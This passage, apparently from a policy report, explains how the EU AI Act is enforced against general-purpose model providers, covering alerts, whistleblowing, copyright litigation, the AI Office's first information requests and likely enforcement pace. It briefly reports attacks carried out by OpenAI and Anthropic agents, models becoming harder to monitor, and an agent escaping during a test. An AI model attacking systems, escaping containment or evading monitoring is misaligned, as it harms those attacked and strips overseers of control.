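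The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model (*Article 90*). Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the rule that at least a simple majority must support an alert, which would be 31 of the panel's 60 experts (European Commission, *AI Act Scientific Panel*). The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, which may be the better option if its members are worried but lack evidence.

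Whistleblowers can stay anonymous both when they report through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* and when they answer the Office's questions. The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors and shareholders, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes that legal protection against retaliation began only in August 2026. The tool is probably the most useful channel for finding false summaries, or dangerous test results that a company kept out of its reports.

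Members of the public have no equivalent way to complain about breaches of the duties on models. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises and expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024) gives everyone a right to complain to national authorities about breaches of the Act, but those authorities cannot enforce the rules for model providers. A researcher who notices a missing summary can write to the AI Office, but has no formal right to have the complaint considered.

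### Why rightsholders still have to go to court

A newspaper that thinks a developer copied its articles also cannot file a formal complaint about the developer's copyright policy or training-content summary, unless it has built its own AI system, such as an archive search tool, on that developer's model. In that case, it could presumably complain as a downstream provider.

The Commission can fine the developer or make it correct its summary, but it cannot award the newspaper damages or a licence fee. Only a court can decide whether the developer infringed the copyright in particular articles.

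The newspaper would not see the Commission's evidence, because the procedural rules give access to the file only to the accused company and its advisers. A corrected summary might help the newspaper in a lawsuit by showing that the developer had scraped its site. It would still need to prove which articles the developer copied, unless lawmakers adopt the presumption of use that the European Parliament wants.

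### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the companies. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* reports that most of the questions concerned safety and copyright, and describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation.

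In the requests, providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose company represents model providers, adds that the AI Office had been very cooperative before August but now expected companies to have their documents ready. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen later said the safety questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, Bot Mutiny reports. She also told Euractiv about letters to developers without a training-content summary, so the Commission is already pursuing some of the easy cases.

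On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's attacks by their agents, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on the 9th. Uuk wrote on 24 November that the Commission had asked both companies for more information, possibly in a second round. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

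Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By 6 December it had announced no formal proceedings against any model provider and no fine. It also had not announced any evaluation, required measure or binding commitment under its new powers.

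### Staff and likely pace

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's unit for the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026, roughly one for each company that received a request in August. Other parts of the Office can share the work, particularly on copyright, but the July 2026 amendment also gave the Office more AI systems to supervise.

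Pour Demain, one of the groups that later signed the open letter on enforcement, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph cites that figure and adds that even fewer independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. A shortage of staff would slow every case, especially those about risk assessment. One official can look online for missing summaries, but repeating a company's hacking tests takes specialists, computing power and weeks of work.

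The Digital Services Act, which the Commission also enforces directly against the largest companies, is the closest guide to the likely pace of enforcement. Its duties for very large platforms began in August 2023. Christoph writes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but fined no one in the first year.

The Commission issued the first fine, €120 million, in December 2025, two years after it opened its case against X. The fine concerned misleading verification badges, an inadequate register of advertisements and researchers' access to data. The Commission was still investigating how X handled the risks of illegal content. In that case, at least, it decided the questions about transparency and design before those about risk.

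If a case against OpenAI or Anthropic opened in December 2026 and took as long, a fine would come around the end of 2028. The AI Office might be faster, since it had already spent a year receiving information from the companies. But it might also be slower, since the DSA team, as Christoph notes, had more staff and years of experience with competition cases. Developers replace their models every few months, so those models would probably be obsolete by 2028. For a dangerous model still in use, interim measures or binding commitments would be more useful than a fine.

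### What the first decisions would show

The Commission could probably finish a case about a missing training-data summary first. That would show other providers that it checks for summaries, but not whether large developers control their models' risks. A decision against a company with a vague summary would be more informative because it would establish how much detail the Act requires. Dozens of other companies would then know whether they had to name the websites they scraped.

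A case about the summer's attacks would take longer and matter more. If the Commission made a developer contain its tests properly, it might prevent another attack, which a list of websites could not do. The case would also raise the question of whether the Act's research exemption covers an agent that escapes during a test. If the Court of Justice decided that it does, the Commission could do little about some of developers' most dangerous work before release unless lawmakers changed the Act. If the Commission won, the decision would give developers their first authoritative example of what "adequate" security means.

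The Commission may prefer to settle such a case with binding commitments. These commitments could improve safety within months but would leave the legal questions unresolved for the next company. Christoph warns that if the first settlements contain only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation. One way to judge a settlement is to check whether it lets the AI Office test the models itself or leaves it relying on the companies' own reports.
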